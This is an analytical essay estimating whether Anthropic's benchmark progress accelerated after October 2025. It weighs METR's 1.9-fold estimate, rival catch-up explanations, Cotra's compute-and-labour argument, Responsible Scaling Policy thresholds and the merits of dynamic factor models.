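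This caution is useful if Mythos Preview was a one-off gain from an unusually large training run. Anyone who took the highest ratio at face value in April would have expected 29 points of progress by October, more than the old trend delivers in two years. The filter can also overestimate progress after a one-off gain. If later frontier models had stayed exactly 5.8 points above the old line, the fast filter's estimate would have kept rising for two more months, to about 25, before falling.

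If the acceleration was real, this caution made the estimates too low. If Anthropic's rate rose to 1.9 times the old trend in October 2025, or about 26 points a year, the fast filter's April estimate was 5 points too low and the slow filter's was 11 points too low. Even with a reading every month, the slow filter's estimate would have reflected only about 70% of the change by October 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI roughly doubling the pace of progress, so an analyst relying on the slow filter could have reported a year after the acceleration that the company was well short of that threshold.

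Mythos Preview was also close to where such an acceleration would have put it. A line that rises 1.9 times as fast from the start of October 2025 is 6.3 points above the old trend by 7 April 2026, and the model was 5.8 points above. Its result was consistent with either a jump or a faster rate, so the rest of the argument depends on later results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest evidence on what came after is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026. A team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures for benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

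METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The estimate has several ranges, which mean different things.

| Figure | Value | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Sampling error within one version of the analysis |
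| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different reasonable choices of method |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | A different set of models |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | Everything METR saw, including evidence it could not publish |

The confidence interval excludes a ratio of 1.1, but one of METR's alternative analyses gave that figure. The choice of method therefore adds at least as much error as the noise in the scores, and the interval on its own is too narrow.

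The drop to 1.4 is the hardest figure to reconcile with the main estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its trend since then look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores less reliable. The two explanations would shift the estimate in opposite directions, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which is right.

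Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough independent check. Lines fitted to the scores of Anthropic's successive best models rise by 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) and by 18.9 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. The second slope is 1.4 times the first, and the difference between them is about twice its standard error. This supports a speed-up at Anthropic but suggests a smaller one than METR's 1.9. The Epoch AI comparison also covers a shorter period and leaves out Mythos Preview and every unreleased model.

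The unreleased internal models that METR plotted continue upwards on the steeper line, which doesn't fit a single step at Mythos with otherwise unchanged progress. Mowshowitz concedes that someone could argue for that reading from the public models alone.

The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 across successive documents is poor evidence that progress sped up. The first figure was only a lower bound, and each figure used a different set of models. All three are also within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a constant ratio in that range would explain them equally well.

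Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also said that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence. The update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so it can't replace the redacted evidence.

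### Whether AI is the cause

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the explanation. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence, that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training work independently.

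Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the effect on researchers must be much larger than the headline. The argument is in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, so their growth rates add:

$$g_E=g_C+g_S.$$

For $g_E$ to double while $g_C$ stays the same, $g_S$ has to rise by a factor of $1+g_E/g_S$. That factor is 3 if software supplies half of the growth and 2.5 if it supplies two-thirds. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of experiment compute, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3, so labour has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after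 several months the labour factor has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

In October, Anthropic staff gave estimates of up to 12 times in informal Slack polls, close to Cotra's figure. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had hardly deliberated over them. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

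The match with Cotra's figure also depends on how researchers' productivity is assumed to affect progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain makes progress 1.6 times faster under Anthropic's estimate and 2.1 times faster under Cotra's. METR's range includes both. The 12-fold gain may itself be far too high. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted even the fourfold figure, if it means that AI help was worth as much as staff working four times as fast at everything.

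Anthropic argued in April that AI had not caused the bend. It had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who traced them to human research done without much help from the models of the time. It had also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that each contribution was smaller than first reported or different. Finally, the slope leading up to a model reflects the AI tools that researchers had while building it, so Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. Those successors exist by November, so the same reasoning now implies that the slope could include Mythos Preview's effect.

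nostalgebraist gives the best rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts that the blogger of that name has kept up since. On this account the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled around the first reasoning models, which put it in the lead, so its trend became the frontier's trend. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024. It roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead in turn. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's break, because coding agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic's break could then be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

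Todd found a similar composition effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

The catch-up explanation fits the public frontier's steady 14 to 15 points a year, the 1.4 figure for all developers, and METR's view that non-AI factors helped in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is now the main reason the pace has held up, but that judgement rests on material Anthropic has redacted. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is good, but the public evidence about why is much weaker.

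If Anthropic was catching up, its rate should level off at about twice the old one, as OpenAI's did. If instead AI is speeding up research and each generation of models helps more, the rate should keep rising. Epoch AI's trend line for the whole industry offers another test. It reaches 168.8 points on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record. If the whole industry had been progressing 1.4 times as fast since October 2025, the frontier would be at about 175 by then.

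This dispute bears on whether Anthropic has met a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

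### What a dynamic factor model would change

A dynamic factor model would remove the need to choose a breakpoint, the least defensible step in these estimates. The filter estimates a rate for every month, so an analyst can calculate a slope ratio by dividing the average rate in one period by the average in another, with an error band for the result. Moving the boundary between the periods by two months would then change the ratio only a little. The ratio would instead depend partly on the prior for how fast the rate can drift, but the analyst can state that prior, in points per year, before seeing the data.

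A state-space model would also use the AI models that frontier series leave out. It would include Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, each with its own measurement error and an allowance for being smaller than the Mythos models. Poorly measured scores would get less weight.

The largest gain would be on the question of catch-up. The model could give each company $c$ a rate made of a shared part and a part of its own:

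$$r_{c,t}=r_t+d_{c,t}$$

The company parts $d_{c,t}$ have to average zero in each month, because otherwise the data can't separate them from the shared rate $r_t$. In this model, nostalgebraist's account of late 2025 is a rise in $d_{c,t}$ for Anthropic alone, while an acceleration of the whole industry is a rise in $r_t$. METR's 1.9 and 1.4 currently come from separate fits that share much of their data, but here they would be two outputs of one fitted model, with a joint error. The model could also include the time horizons, provided the ECI scores leave them out.

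Still, the evidence is limited. Anthropic had six public frontier models between September 2025 and June 2026, and the change in slope across that boundary is 5.7 points a year with a standard error of 2.9. A factor model's estimates would reflect this uncertainty, but the model could reduce it only a little because the other benchmarks cover the same few models.

Better statistics can't replace the redacted data. Anthropic withheld material because it might help competitors, so the most informative results are the most likely to be missing, and a Kalman filter can't simply skip them. An outside analyst would have to model Anthropic's decisions about what to withhold without any data on them. Better statistics also can't broaden the internal benchmarks in the AECI. These mostly test well-defined tasks with checkable answers, so even a carefully estimated common factor would measure progress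 only on that kind of task.

A factor model would not identify the cause either, even if an analyst added research inputs to the panel, such as training compute, spending on reinforcement learning and the share of code that AI writes. All of these grew over the same twelve months in which Anthropic's rate rose. Because there is only one rise to explain, the model could attribute it to any of them, and the loadings would mostly reflect the priors. Separating their effects requires variation that the scores don't contain, for example from companies that adopted AI assistance at different times while their spending grew at a similar pace, or from experiments in which some research teams work without AI for a while.
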